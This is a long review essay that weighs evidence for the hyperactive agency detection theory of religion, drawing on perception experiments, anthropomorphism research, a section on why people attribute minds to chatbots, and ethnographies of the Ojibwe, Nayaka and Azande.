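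The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against HADD than a report of "no significant effect" suggests, but it is not strong evidence for HADD either. People may expect hostile beings to come looking for them and neutral ones to keep away, in which case the description changed how many encounters they expected after all. Participants may also have pressed the button on weaker evidence because missing an enemy seemed worse, which would be caution rather than false perception.

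More anxious participants pressed the button more often in both groups, with a modest correlation of 0.24. They rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so it may have been either a cause or a result of hearing beings.

In participants' own descriptions, the researchers counted 161 reports based on sound and 57 based on sight. Only three reports described seeing a being or figure. Most of the other sightings were of silhouettes, shadows, or shapes that turned out to be trees or stones. People often imagined things that matched what they had been told beforehand. Some in the hostile group pictured predators or Slenderman, a faceless monster from internet horror stories, while some in the neutral group pictured forest fairies.

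People also revised their judgements. Twenty-nine participants in the hostile group and 17 in the neutral group regretted pressing the button, for instance because they had pressed it twice or realised that they had made the sound themselves. Another 19 regretted not pressing it, including some who had heard or felt something but thought that a detection required seeing it. The number of presses is therefore only a rough measure of how often people sensed an agent, and a poor measure of what they believed afterwards.

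### Expectations that evolved

Predictive processing allows some expectations to be inherited rather than learned. In their reply to Andersen, Maij and van Elk suggest that natural selection supplied some of them, which they call evolved priors. They point out that people learn to fear animals, heights and thunder more easily than cars or handguns, although cars and guns are now more dangerous. Babies also quickly associate snakes with fear. An inherited expectation of predators could explain much of what Barrett attributed to HADD.

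This is plausible for snakes, but it does not show that people expect agents in general. Thunder and heights are not agents, so some of the examples show a readiness to learn about old dangers of any kind. Quickly learning to fear snakes is also different from seeing snakes that are not there.

The suggestion makes the two theories harder to tell apart. The psychologists Pehr Granqvist and Frances Nkara observe in another reply to Andersen that a predictive model could include a built-in prior for agents so high that experience hardly changed it. That would restate HADD in terms of probability. Experiments can test the idea only if its defenders say how high the prior is and how quickly it changes. People who leaned towards "no agent" when they watched the walking dots cannot have had a very high prior for human figures in those displays.

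Maij and van Elk also question whether such tasks can detect an evolved bias. The participants made deliberate decisions about what they had consciously seen, and a bias might make somebody flinch or back away without affecting those decisions. Maij and van Elk therefore recommend measuring bodily reactions such as sweating. This criticism is fair, but a reaction that never reaches awareness would be unlikely to lead people to believe in spirits.

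Sasaki and Cohen ask where the brain's candidate explanations come from. A noise could have an unlimited number of causes, too many to consider, so they argue that specialised mechanisms must put agents on a shortlist. The brain does seem to need some such shortlist, but it can include agents without giving them too high a probability.

They also argue that a true Bayesian who never saw a spirit would eventually conclude that there were none, and that people's failure to do so suggests a built-in prior. This argument's strength depends on how visible spirits are supposed to be. Suppose someone gives even odds that a house has a ghost, and thinks a ghost would show itself on one night in a hundred. After a quiet night, the probability should fall only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. After a hundred quiet nights it should still be about 27 per cent, and a neighbour's story could easily raise it again.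 Andersen notes that most religions describe spirits as invisible or elusive, which would protect belief in them from this kind of evidence.

Guthrie, whose theory of anthropomorphism inspired HADD, argues in his reply to Andersen that the experiments Andersen relies on tested side questions, such as whether believers in the paranormal make more mistakes than sceptics, and not whether people look for agents first. He also denies that his theory implies people are oversensitive to agents, and says their sensitivity is about right. If so, false alarms alone cannot confirm his theory.

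### Believers and sceptics

If false detections lead people to believe in spirits, we might expect people who make more of them to believe more, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2013 experiment with the walking dots, van Elk found that believers in the paranormal were more likely than sceptics to report walkers at low and moderate noise levels, but not at high ones. Another team found that religious and paranormal believers more often saw faces in objects and scenery. But in a 2015 study, van Elk found that paranormal believers were more accurate than sceptics at telling noisy images of faces from those of houses.

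Van Elk and three colleagues followed this in 2016 with five experiments in which people saw words about humans or supernatural beings before looking for agents. Only the words about humans helped them detect agents. Results differed between more and less religious people in three of the five experiments. In 2020 Tratner and colleagues studied the question in virtual reality, and Szymanek and colleagues list that study among those that give the proposed link little support.

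Later studies from the laboratories described above mostly found no link between agency detection and supernatural belief. Maij and colleagues found no relation between response bias and religious or paranormal belief. In the hostile forest, the number of detections was unrelated to participants' religion, spirituality or belief in supernatural agents. The 2026 study of walking dots found no direct link either. However, the Amsterdam and forest samples included few religious people, which makes a relation harder to find.

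These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they might seem. If everyone has the same device, it cannot explain why one person believes in ghosts and another does not, and Maij and colleagues note that Guthrie and Barrett may never have meant it to. The device might make spirits believable everywhere, while upbringing determines who believes in them. But in that case, finding the predicted difference between believers and sceptics would not support the theory either.

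A positive link would also be hard to interpret, because belief may come first. Andersen points out that religious upbringing and attendance at rituals predict belief better than personal encounters with spirits do. People learn from others where to expect spirits, and many practices then weaken the evidence from their senses by having them close their eyes, sit in silence or meet at night. They may take an ambiguous sound there as confirmation of what they have learned, and their story about it raises other people's expectations.

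Neil Van Leeuwen and van Elk propose that people who already hold general religious beliefs seek out situations in which they might have an experience of their own, and then interpret what happens in the light of those beliefs. For example, someone who has heard that an old chapel is haunted may go there after dark because of the story. On this view, people with no interest in ghosts may hear just as many creaking floorboards, but they don't seek them out or treat them as evidence of ghosts.

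In her reply to Andersen, the psychologist Aiyana Willard goes further. She argues that if people mistake a noise for a ghost in the same way that a skier mistakes one for an avalanche, false detections explain nothing special about religion. They help to maintain whatever people already believe. Guthrie answers that learning from others cannot be the whole explanation, since somebody must have held the belief first. This is correct, but a few people are enough to start a belief, and a false detection is only one way they might have acquired it.

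### Felt presences

People sometimes sense that somebody is nearby without seeing or hearing anything that would explain it. These felt presences are well known from sleep paralysis, in which a person wakes unable to move and may be convinced that someone is in the room. They are a difficulty for any theory in which an ambiguous sight or sound, such as a rustle in the grass, triggers the detection of an agent, because they may occur without one.

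The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that he could make 80 per cent of people feel a presence with a "God helmet", which applied weak magnetic fields to the sides of the head. He thought that each half of the brain had its own sense of self, and that people felt a presence when the right half's self intruded on the left's. In 2005 Pehr Granqvist and colleagues borrowed equipment from Persinger's laboratory and switched the fields on for some participants and off for others, without participants or experimenters knowing which. The fields made no difference. Some people in both groups had unusual experiences, and more suggestible people reported more of them. Persinger objected, among other things, that the exposure had been too short, but Granqvist's team produced e-mails showing that he had recommended its length.

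Andersen and colleagues later gave people a sham helmet, told them it would make them sense a presence, and blocked out most sights and sounds. Some felt a presence, spiritists more often than a comparison group. Expectation was therefore enough to produce the feeling in some people, even without an ambiguous figure to misread.

People who sense an unseen agent may be sensing their own movements. When a person moves, the brain predicts what the movement will feel and sound like. If the prediction is right, the movement feels like the person's own, and if it is wrong, the movement can seem to come from elsewhere. Andersen describes a study of Ouija board enthusiasts, who rest their fingers together on a pointer that moves between letters. Eye-tracking showed that they were worse at predicting where the pointer would go when they were trying to contact spirits than when they were deliberately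 spelling out words.

Several agents really do move the pointer, but the players are wrong about which ones. Some "false" detections in the virtual forest involved the same mistake. Participants heard their own virtual footsteps, or branches cracking under their virtual feet, and thought someone else was making the sounds. They were right that an agent was responsible, but they mistook their own sounds for part of their surroundings. Because they were not really walking, their muscles and joints gave them no sensations to match what they heard. Szymanek and colleagues suggest that this mismatch made the footsteps seem foreign.

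The explanation is still speculative because the forest experiment did not vary the mismatch. Researchers could test it by delaying the footsteps by different amounts to see whether people report more company as the delay grows.

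## Questionnaires about weather, machines and luck

In the experiments with noise and mist, people could mistake one thing for another because they could not see or hear it well. But people also attribute minds to things they can see clearly. If someone says that their laptop hates them, a second look will not change what they say. They may believe that it has feelings, they may find it easier to deal with if they treat it as though it does, or they may just be complaining. Only the belief would be over-detection. Psychologists mostly study such attributions by asking questions, so they have to work out which of these things people mean when they answer yes.

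### Children, the sun and the wind

In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether the sun knows that it is shining, whether the wind feels anything when it blows, and which things are alive. He concluded in *The Child's Conception of the World* (1926) that young children are animists and outgrow animism in four rough stages. The youngest treat almost anything active or useful as alive or aware. Somewhat older children include only things that move, such as bicycles. From about eight they include only things that move by themselves, which rules out bicycles but not the sun, the wind or rivers. At eleven or twelve they include only animals, or only animals and plants.

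The rule Piaget's eight-year-olds followed resembles the cue adults respond to when a dot changes course on an empty screen. The rule works for most things a child meets but fails for the wind, whose causes a child cannot see. A child who calls the wind alive may therefore have a fairly ordinary idea of life but know little about weather, as Hume would have expected.

Piaget's questions may also have produced some of the animism. Asking a child whether the sun knows it is shining suggests that the sun might know things. Piaget knew this and tried to separate real convictions from answers he had prompted or the child had made up for fun, but that is hard to do in a conversation. Children may also use "alive" to mean "active", much as adults speak of a live wire.

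Later researchers found children more discriminating. In 1932 the anthropologist Margaret Mead reported that children among the Manus, in what is now Papua New Guinea, rarely explained events by spirits or by the wishes of objects, although Manus adults often did. In 1988 the psychologists Christine Massey and Rochel Gelman showed three- and four-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar animals, vehicles and statues and asked whether each could go up a hill by itself. The children mostly said the animals could and the statues could not, even when a statue looked like an animal. They did better than Piaget's theory suggests, probably because the question was concrete and animals and statues are easier to understand than the sun.

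Children still use people as a model for other living things. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, notes that young children in industrialised cities tend to attribute human capacities to animals until they learn more biology. They are guessing from the case they know best, which need not involve any special readiness to detect agents.

### Three causes of anthropomorphism

Even adults talk to cars and plants. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three causes of this tendency to treat nonhuman things as human. First, people know more about humans than about anything else, and they use this knowledge more when it comes to mind easily and seems to apply. Second, they want to understand and influence what happens around them, and treating a thing as if it had a mind can help them do so. Third, they want company, so lonely people have more reason to find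 a companion in a pet or a gadget.

None of these causes involves predators. The theory also predicts that people will anthropomorphise in some circumstances and not in others. Waytz thinks Hume was right about what triggers the habit but wrong to describe people as applying it to every object.

Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), in *Who Sees Human?*, introduced a questionnaire to measure how individuals differ in how much they anthropomorphize. It has 15 questions about animals, natural things and machines, such as how far a tree has a mind of its own, which people answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). Another 15 questions, about traits such as durability and good looks, show whether someone gives high ratings to everything. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* quotes one of these, about how lethargic the average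 camera is. It is unclear what a rating of 3 would mean for the lethargy of a camera or the free will of a mountain.

Typical scores are fairly low. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, participants averaged 46.5 out of 150 on the questions about minds, or about 3 per question. However, a total score cannot show over-detection, because a third of these questions concern animals. Someone who gave every animal a 10 and every machine, mountain and tree a 0 would score 50, above the average, without attributing a mind to anything except animals. Separate scores for animals and for everything else are more useful. *Imagining Others' Minds*, which describes a version for children, reports that the answers fall into two related groups, one for animals and the other for technology and nature.

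The questionnaire also seems to measure something different from the quick reactions that HADD is supposed to explain. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, younger adults scored higher on the questionnaire than older adults (53 against 40), but the older adults were more sensitive in a task that measured anthropomorphism indirectly. *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* compared participants in Germany, Canada and Denmark and found that their scores on a short form of the questionnaire did not predict their scores on a separate scale about houses.

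Another questionnaire asks about everyday thoughts. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* describes it as more intuitive than the abstract questions about whether things have minds. One item, quoted in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, is about sometimes wondering whether a computer deliberately slows down after being shouted at. People can truthfully agree because the thought has crossed their mind, even if they are certain it is false.

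Scores on the 2010 questionnaire predict how much moral concern people show for a thing and how much they trust it, so the answers are not just a manner of speaking. But people can feel concern for something without believing it has a mind, as they do when they cry over characters in novels.

### Machines that misbehave

In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a driver who takes it for granted when the car starts, but attributes a mind to the car and gets angry with it when it doesn't. The driver then calls a mechanic, who won't treat the car as if it had a mind.

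In studies published in 2010, Waytz and several colleagues tested whether unpredictability is linked to seeing minds in machines. People attributed more of a mind to their computers if the computers broke down more often. In three experiments, participants attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. Brain regions that people use to think about other minds became more active when participants judged the unpredictable gadgets. This makes it less likely that participants were only speaking figuratively, but imagining a mind might activate the same regions as believing in one.

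Unpredictable behaviour is also weak evidence of agency. Animals are harder to predict than toasters, so somebody who knew nothing else about two devices could reasonably think the erratic one was more like an animal. An experiment by the same group avoids this problem. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered some of them money to predict what it would do. Those participants rated the robot as more humanlike, although the offer was no evidence about the robot. This is the best evidence that wanting to predict something leads people to attribute a mind to it, but the participants offered money may have watched more closely and noticed more of what the robot was doing.

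Some findings in this literature are about what kind of mind people think an agent has, rather than whether they detect an agent. In an earlier experiment, people attributed more human characteristics to a dog that moved unpredictably than to one that moved predictably. A dog is an agent however it moves, so this difference doesn't measure agent detection.

Describing a thing in human terms may also make people feel that they understand it. Waytz and colleagues had people write about a puppy, a robot, a mobile alarm clock and some animated shapes, describing two in human terms and the other two objectively. Afterwards people felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had humanised, though Waytz leaves open whether they really could. Figures of speech can also affect expectations that have nothing to do with minds. People who read descriptions of the stock market in human terms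 become more inclined to expect its current trend to continue, and the wording can do this even if they don't think the market wants anything.

### Losses, wins and hidden players

People also look for somebody responsible when they have bad luck. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, Morewedge (2009) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants guessed whether a human or a computer had made each offer, and they guessed a human more often when the offer was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually good.

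That could be a sensible inference, because a human has a reason to keep the money and a computer does not. But the difference remained when the human proposers had nothing to gain. In two further experiments, participants bet on gambles and judged whether another person, who had no stake in the outcome, had influenced it. They suspected this person more often after losing than after winning, although they knew both were equally likely.

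An impartial person makes a loss no more likely than a win, so losing is not evidence that the person was involved. Suspecting involvement more often after losses than after wins is therefore an error, but it doesn't show that people see too many agents overall. Suppose somebody intervenes in half of 100 gambles, and the player loses 50 and wins 50. A player who suspects interference in 30 of the losses and 10 of the wins is strongly biased towards blaming others for losses, but has reported only 40 interventions when there were 50.

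Error management theory can explain this pattern, because overlooking someone who is causing you losses is probably worse than overlooking someone who is helping you. A simpler possible explanation is that people look harder for explanations of bad events and like to take credit for good ones. Morewedge favours something like the second explanation in Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*. He says that people prone to this bias may feel that their computer is out to get them when it deletes a file. His experiments are weaker support for that example, because the participants knew that a person might be involved. His other example is the "Curse of the Bambino", which Boston Red Sox fans blamed for 86 years without a championship, though many who spoke of it were presumably joking.

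### Accidents and intentions

Even when people know that an agent caused something, they may not know whether the agent meant to do it. In 2008 the psychologist Evelyn Rosset gave participants sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which describe things that people do either deliberately or by accident. Participants who had to answer quickly called more of the actions intentional. Rosset concluded that people first treat every action as intentional and need time and effort to reach any other explanation.

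This "intentionality bias" is close to what Lisdorf suggested in place of HADD, but the evidence for it has weakened. *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes, Sandry and colleagues, 2012) compared hurried and unhurried judgements and found that time pressure made no difference. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, the opposite of what we would expect if people assumed intention by default.

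Hurrying people is a questionable way to reveal a default. Psychologists have also used it to argue that adults secretly believe in purposes in nature, for example that the sun shines to nurture life. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* reports two large online studies in which hurried participants accepted more false explanations in general, so people who accept an explanation based on purpose under time pressure may simply be making more mistakes. The usual rules for excluding participants also removed different kinds of people from the hurried and unhurried groups.

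Another kind of test uses films of a finger strapped to a button. In a 2014 experiment by James Moore and a colleague, a device always pulled the finger down, but participants believed that the person sometimes pressed the button. They judged the movement intentional more often than not, but they all saw the same clip. *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* (Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues, 2025) used four clips and analysed the answers of 41 people. They judged about 67 per cent of the movements intentional when the finger was bent, as it normally is when someone presses a button, but only about 27 per cent when it was straight. Overall, they judged slightly less than half of the movements intentional, so they had no general bias towards seeing intention. They were also quicker to say "intentional" about a bent finger and "unintentional" about a straight one, which suggests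 that they were comparing the posture with what they knew about pressing buttons.

These films cannot measure accuracy very well. During filming, an experimenter moved the button with a metal stick while the model moved the finger in time with it, so it is unclear which answer was right.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the action. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) describes an experiment in which 56 students read about a businessman who gave 10 million dollars to a school system serving poor children. In one version he simply decided to do it, and in the other a group had threatened to kill him if he did not. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how intentional his actions were.

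| Description of what he did | Gave freely | Gave under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, such as writing the cheque | 6.18 | 4.76 |
| Abstract, such as helping the children | 5.68 | 2.44 |

Monroe and colleagues suggest that people judge concrete acts intentional almost by default and consider motives only when judging abstract ones. The ratings support part of this, but the threat also lowered the ratings for writing the cheque, which the man must have done deliberately. Some students therefore probably took "intentionally" to mean "willingly". Nobody in this study saw an intention where there was no agent, and overrating people's intentions would not by itself lead anyone to attribute intentions to a storm.

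### Lost control and imagined patterns

If people attribute minds to things in order to feel in control, taking control away should make them do it more. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky tested a related idea in a series of experiments reported in 2008. They made some participants feel they lacked control by giving them random feedback on a task or having them write about a time when they had no control. According to Waytz, these participants more often saw objects in fuzzy images and patterns in the stock market, and were more willing to believe in superstitions and conspiracies.

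Of these results, only those about conspiracies concern agents, because a conspiracy theory explains events as intended by a group of people. The others concern patterns such as an object in a field of dots, which may be inanimate, like a chair, or a trend in share prices, which nobody planned.

The effect has also failed to replicate. In *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception* (2018), Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tried several ways of reducing people's sense of control and several measures of imagined patterns, and found no increase. In the same year, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Aaron Kay, who led the original research, tested a similar claim that threatening people's sense of control strengthens their belief in a God who controls events. They found no such increase among 829 people in the Netherlands and the United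 States.

These failures may mean that a few minutes of writing about helplessness does not make people feel helpless enough, whereas facing a drought might. But the experiments are no longer evidence that losing control makes people imagine agents.

### Explanation by minds

Willard and Russell-Wilks base their replacement for HADD mainly on research into why people attribute minds to things. In their account, people begin with something important that they cannot explain, such as an unusually bad storm, and would rather have some explanation than none. If they know of no simpler cause, they turn to the kind they understand best, the thoughts and wishes of a mind. This explanation also gives them a way to respond, since people who think the storm is angry can try to appease it. Other people then repeat the explanation and add to it, for instance by working out what makes the storm angry,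 until it becomes part of a religion.

This account does not require anyone to mistake a sound for an agent. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that many gods have no bodies that anyone could glimpse in the bushes. They also argue that the predator explanation is incomplete. A person who suspects a lion is nearby should run and does not need to consider what the lion thinks of them, whereas believing in a god involves considering what the god thinks and wants. They cite research showing that this kind of reasoning takes enough effort to distract people from other tasks.

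The paid predictions about the robot and the attributions to unpredictable machines both fit this account well. HADD does not obviously predict either, because the participants could see what they were judging. The account also explains why supernatural explanations of disease and weather have become less common. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, people in China gave up rainmaking rituals because they had learned a different explanation of what causes rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed.

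Other evidence is less favourable to Willard and Russell-Wilks's claim that people turn to minds only with effort. Some of it comes from studies they cite themselves to show how common explanations by purpose are. In these studies, distracted adults and people with impaired reasoning were more likely to say that natural things exist for a purpose. If distraction makes such explanations more common, they cannot take much effort. The criticism of the research on hurried judgements reduces this conflict, but it also takes away some of the evidence that Willard and Russell-Wilks rely on.

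If thinking about supernatural minds takes effortful reasoning about mental states, people who find that reasoning difficult might think about supernatural minds less. Early research suggested that autistic people believed in God less for this reason, but later research found no difference, and some autistic people anthropomorphize a lot. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that being able to think about minds is different from being inclined to. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the theory with fewer predictions about who will believe.

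They also have to explain why people so often take the missing cause to be a mind. They accept that people also explain misfortune by karma, which need not involve any agent, and that people use several explanations at once. Someone who knows that germs cause an illness may still ask why it struck them and not a neighbour. Beliefs about witchcraft show that people do reason this way, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can say that science supplied the simpler cause when belief in a spirit fades, and that the spirit explains something else when the belief persists.

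Researchers could test the claim about effort by asking people to explain the behaviour of an unpredictable gadget, some of them while remembering a long number. The distracted group should attribute a mind to the gadget less often than the others if doing so takes effort, and at least as often if it is automatic. The researchers would also need to find out what participants believed. They might offer money for correctly predicting whether politeness improved the gadget's behaviour, since only someone who believed it had a mind would bet that it did.

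### Minds attributed to chatbots

The difference between speech and belief matters in practice now that people use chatbots. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, apply HADD to chatbots, suggesting that people who readily suspect a lion in the grass will also readily suspect a mind in a machine. They compare the current uncertainty about AI to the misty virtual forest, and suggest that people's expectations matter here too. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He had told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. His question resembles Piaget's question about the sun, but Lemoine could put it to LaMDA itself.

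Surveys give very different figures depending on the question. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of 300 people in the United States attributed at least some capacity for conscious experience to ChatGPT. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that about one in five American adults believed in 2023 that some AI system was already sentient. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the American public how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

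These results are compatible. A person who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a chatbot has experiences may well choose an answer slightly above "not at all", and would then count among the two-thirds without believing that it does. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, so they may not describe people who have since used much more capable systems.

HADD explains these attributions poorly, because it concerns reactions to slight evidence, such as a rustle, and conversation is not slight evidence. Until recently, almost anything that could hold a long and sensible conversation was a person. Reinecke and colleagues stress how strong a cue language is. In one experiment they describe, babies of about a year watched an adult talk to a furry box that beeped in reply. When the box then turned to one side, the babies looked the same way, as they would with a person. People who respond to a chatbot's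 fluency are using a cue that used to be excellent but has become less reliable.

Unpredictability does not explain everything either. Reinecke and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more of a mind to ChatGPT after using it. Familiarity should make a chatbot more predictable, so people should have less need to explain its behaviour by giving it a mind. They may discover abilities they had not expected, or come to enjoy its company, which is the third cause Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo propose.

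Reinecke and colleagues say that people perceive agency in chatbots where it probably does not exist. Whether this is over-detection depends on what people attribute to the system. A system that carries out a long task and tries another method when one fails is an agent under the broad definition, whether or not it feels anything. It may therefore be correct to say that the system is trying to fix a program. Its behaviour is much weaker evidence for the further claim that it is enjoying the work.

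## Fieldwork on animism and misfortune

Few people in Chicago have a settled view on whether a mountain has free will, so their answers to a questionnaire may reveal little about what they believe. In many other societies, people talk to particular stones, bargain with beings in the forest or look for the witch they blame for an illness, and they act on what they conclude. Anthropologists who live with them can compare what they say with what they do, which makes it easier to tell a belief from a figure of speech. This comparison doesn't show whether the belief began with a mistake about something seen or heard.

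### Some stones and not others

The American anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell did fieldwork in the 1930s among the Ojibwe of the Berens River in Canada. Ojibwe grammar divides nouns into two classes, which linguists call animate and inanimate, and the word for stone is animate. Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are."

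The Ojibwe thought a particular stone was alive because somebody had seen it act, and they did not expect ordinary stones to do anything. Hallowell heard about one stone that rolled around a ceremonial lodge behind the man leading the ceremony, and another that opened its mouth when its owner tapped it with a knife. A trader who dug up a boulder in his potato patch showed it to John Duck, who led ceremonies. Duck bent down, asked the boulder whether it had ever been in his lodge, and reported that the answer was no. In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960), Hallowell called such beings "other-than-human persons" and concluded that the action of persons is the key to how the Ojibwe understand the world.

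The old man thought most stones were just stones, so he clearly did not see agents on slight evidence. The evidence that mattered was a stone moving by itself, and that kind of movement also makes a dot on a screen look alive. Anyone who watched a boulder follow a man around a tent would suspect an agent, though a sceptic would look for a hidden person moving it. If the Ojibwe were wrong about that stone, the mistake was probably in what people saw, remembered or repeated, because the conclusion they drew was reasonable.

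Their beliefs about thunder depended less on any single event. They attributed it to Thunder Birds, and Hallowell noticed that thunderstorms in the region come and go with the migrating birds. During one storm an old man asked his wife whether she had heard what was said, and she replied that she hadn't caught it. The couple did not have to judge whether the thunder came from an agent, because they had believed all their lives that it did.

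### Stones and elephants among the Nayaka

In the late 1970s the anthropologist Nurit Bird-David began living with the Nayaka, hunter-gatherers in the forests of South India. The Nayaka interact with beings they call *devaru*, which include certain stones, hills and animals. One woman said that a stone devaru had come towards her while she was digging for roots. A man said that another stone devaru had jumped into his sister-in-law's lap while she was resting under a tree. Both women took the stones home. The Nayaka also hold gatherings where performers in trance speak for the devaru, while everyone else jokes and bargains with the devaru and complains to them about illness.

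Bird-David argued in *"Animism" Revisited* (1999) that the Nayaka get to know a stone as a person by dealing with it, without first deciding that it has a mind. It remains a person as long as the relationship lasts. Parents do something similar when they talk to a newborn long before it can understand them.

The Nayaka's treatment of elephants shows that the word *devaru* does not mean "agent". According to Bird-David, they regarded an elephant as devaru when it walked among their huts without doing harm and looked them in the eye. They spoke of elephants that had trampled other people's huts simply as elephants. All of these animals were agents, so an observer who translated *devaru* as "agent" would have to conclude that the Nayaka did not recognise the dangerous ones as agents.

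### The granary and the second spear

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard worked in the late 1920s among the Azande, a farming people of central Africa. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), he described how they explain the collapse of an old granary on people sitting in its shade. They know that termites eat the supports and that people sit there to escape the heat. They use witchcraft to explain why the granary fell while these particular people were underneath. They call witchcraft the "second spear". When an elephant kills a man, they say that the elephant and witchcraft killed him together, like two hunters spearing the same animal.

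Evans-Pritchard pointed out that Europeans have no answer to this question except coincidence. Statistics can explain why such accidents happen to somebody, but not why they happened to a particular victim. Suppose a district has 1,000 granaries, each of which stands for ten years and has people under it for two hours a day. About 100 will collapse each year, about eight of them while people are underneath.

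The Azande do not blame witchcraft for every misfortune. Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, note that an Azande man who hurts his foot is unlikely to blame witchcraft unless the injury is severe or becomes seriously infected.

The Azande consult an oracle to find out who was responsible for a misfortune. A specialist gives a chicken a measured dose of poison while someone asks a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether the chicken lives or dies. Evans-Pritchard reported that a verdict also required the opposite result from a second chicken, so if the first chicken's death meant guilt, the second had to live. If the poison killed half of all chickens at random, each suspect would have a one in four chance of a confirmed guilty verdict. A family that asked about four suspects would then have about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one culprit,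 even if nobody had seen or heard anything suspicious.

### Animism as a mistake of perception

Scholars have interpreted cases like these as errors of perception, as explanations of important events, or as the result of a different standard for what counts as an agent. Guthrie takes the first view, arguing that animism starts when somebody mistakes an ambiguous thing for a living being. The Nayaka stories about stones fit this theory best, because they are about people in a forest, where a sudden movement might well be an animal. Digging can dislodge a stone, so the woman looking for roots may really have seen one roll towards her.

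But she then took the stone home. People usually drop a false alarm after a second look, whereas this encounter led to a lasting relationship. Bird-David objected that Guthrie's theory could at best explain why people make a momentary mistake, not why they would hold on to it and build on it. The theory has even more trouble with the Azande. When a granary falls, they suspect a neighbour whom everyone can see, and nobody takes the granary itself for a witch. If they are mistaken, it is about what the neighbour caused.

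Planer and Sterelny also doubt that evolved vigilance explains why so many societies blame deaths and accidents on other people's magic. People in many of these societies already believe in dangerous spirits. A bias towards seeing agents could lead them to blame a spirit, so it does not explain why they so often blame a human. Planer and Sterelny also question whether false alarms did little harm. They argue that humans have been armed hunters since at least the Middle Pleistocene, hundreds of thousands of years ago, and that a hunter who keeps avoiding imaginary enemies will miss large, rare meals. If the danger was that other people were plotting, believing in sorcery could make it worse, because someone who leaves camp to hide their urine from sorcerers gives real enemies a chance to gossip.

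The argument about hunters is the weakest of these. Planer and Sterelny accept that earlier hominins were probably prey, so later humans could have inherited their vigilance. That vigilance would have disappeared only if it did enough harm, and nobody has measured how much harm it did.

Fieldwork cannot show whether the people in these cases perceive too many agents. An ethnographer usually hears about an encounter afterwards, from somebody who knows how such stories are told. Nobody records the thousands of times when the same person passed a stone and thought nothing of it, so researchers cannot calculate a false alarm rate. Someone with unbiased perception could have learned every belief described here from their parents. Researchers could test this by giving the Nayaka the tasks with walking dots and hidden voices. If people who talk with devaru were no more likely than others to report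 a walker when none was there, their animism would probably not come from a stronger tendency to detect agents.

### Explaining misfortune

If people appeal to minds when they know of no simpler cause, as Willard and Russell-Wilks propose, supernatural explanations should be most common for events without an obvious culprit. Joshua Jackson and colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper using ethnographies of 114 nonindustrial societies. *Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social Phenomena*, an earlier version of the paper, covered 109 societies. In that version, research assistants recorded whether people in each society explained six kinds of harmful event by gods, spirits, witches or other supernatural causes. The assistants recorded an explanation as absent only if the ethnography described the event, so an ethnography that never mentioned theft did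 not count as evidence that people had no supernatural explanation for it.

The researchers report in Behavioral Scientist's *God of the Gaps* that they found supernatural explanations of disease in 96 per cent of societies, of food scarcity in 92 per cent and of natural hazards in 90 per cent. For events that people cause, the figures were 82 per cent for murder, 67 per cent for warfare and 26 per cent for theft. According to the British Psychological Society, the only society with no documented supernatural explanation of any of these events was the Burusho, who live in what is now northern Pakistan.

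Jackson and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to look for someone's intention behind events, which leads them to infer an unseen agent when they can't see a person responsible. They suggest that this tendency may have evolved to detect threats. But Hume's account predicts the same difference, because people who know who stole a goat have less left to explain than people whose goats are dying of an unknown disease. The result therefore doesn't favour either account.

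It also does not show how often people blamed agents. The Thonga of southern Africa had a medicine that was supposed to ferment through a hole in its container when war was near. The medicine counted as a supernatural explanation of warfare, although it had no goals of its own.

The high figure for murder may reflect how Jackson and colleagues classified deaths. Their examples of supernatural explanations of murder include a passage about the Papago of North America, who attributed many fatal illnesses and sudden deaths to witchcraft. An outsider would call many of these deaths natural. If the researchers often classified such deaths as murder, the real gap between natural events and events caused by people is wider than the figures suggest.

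Supernatural explanations for social events were more common in larger societies, and in those with money and more specialised technology, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to invoke the supernatural to explain natural events*. The researchers suggest that one reason is that a thief or murderer is more likely to remain unidentified in a large society. This again fits the idea that people turn to the supernatural when they don't know who or what was responsible.

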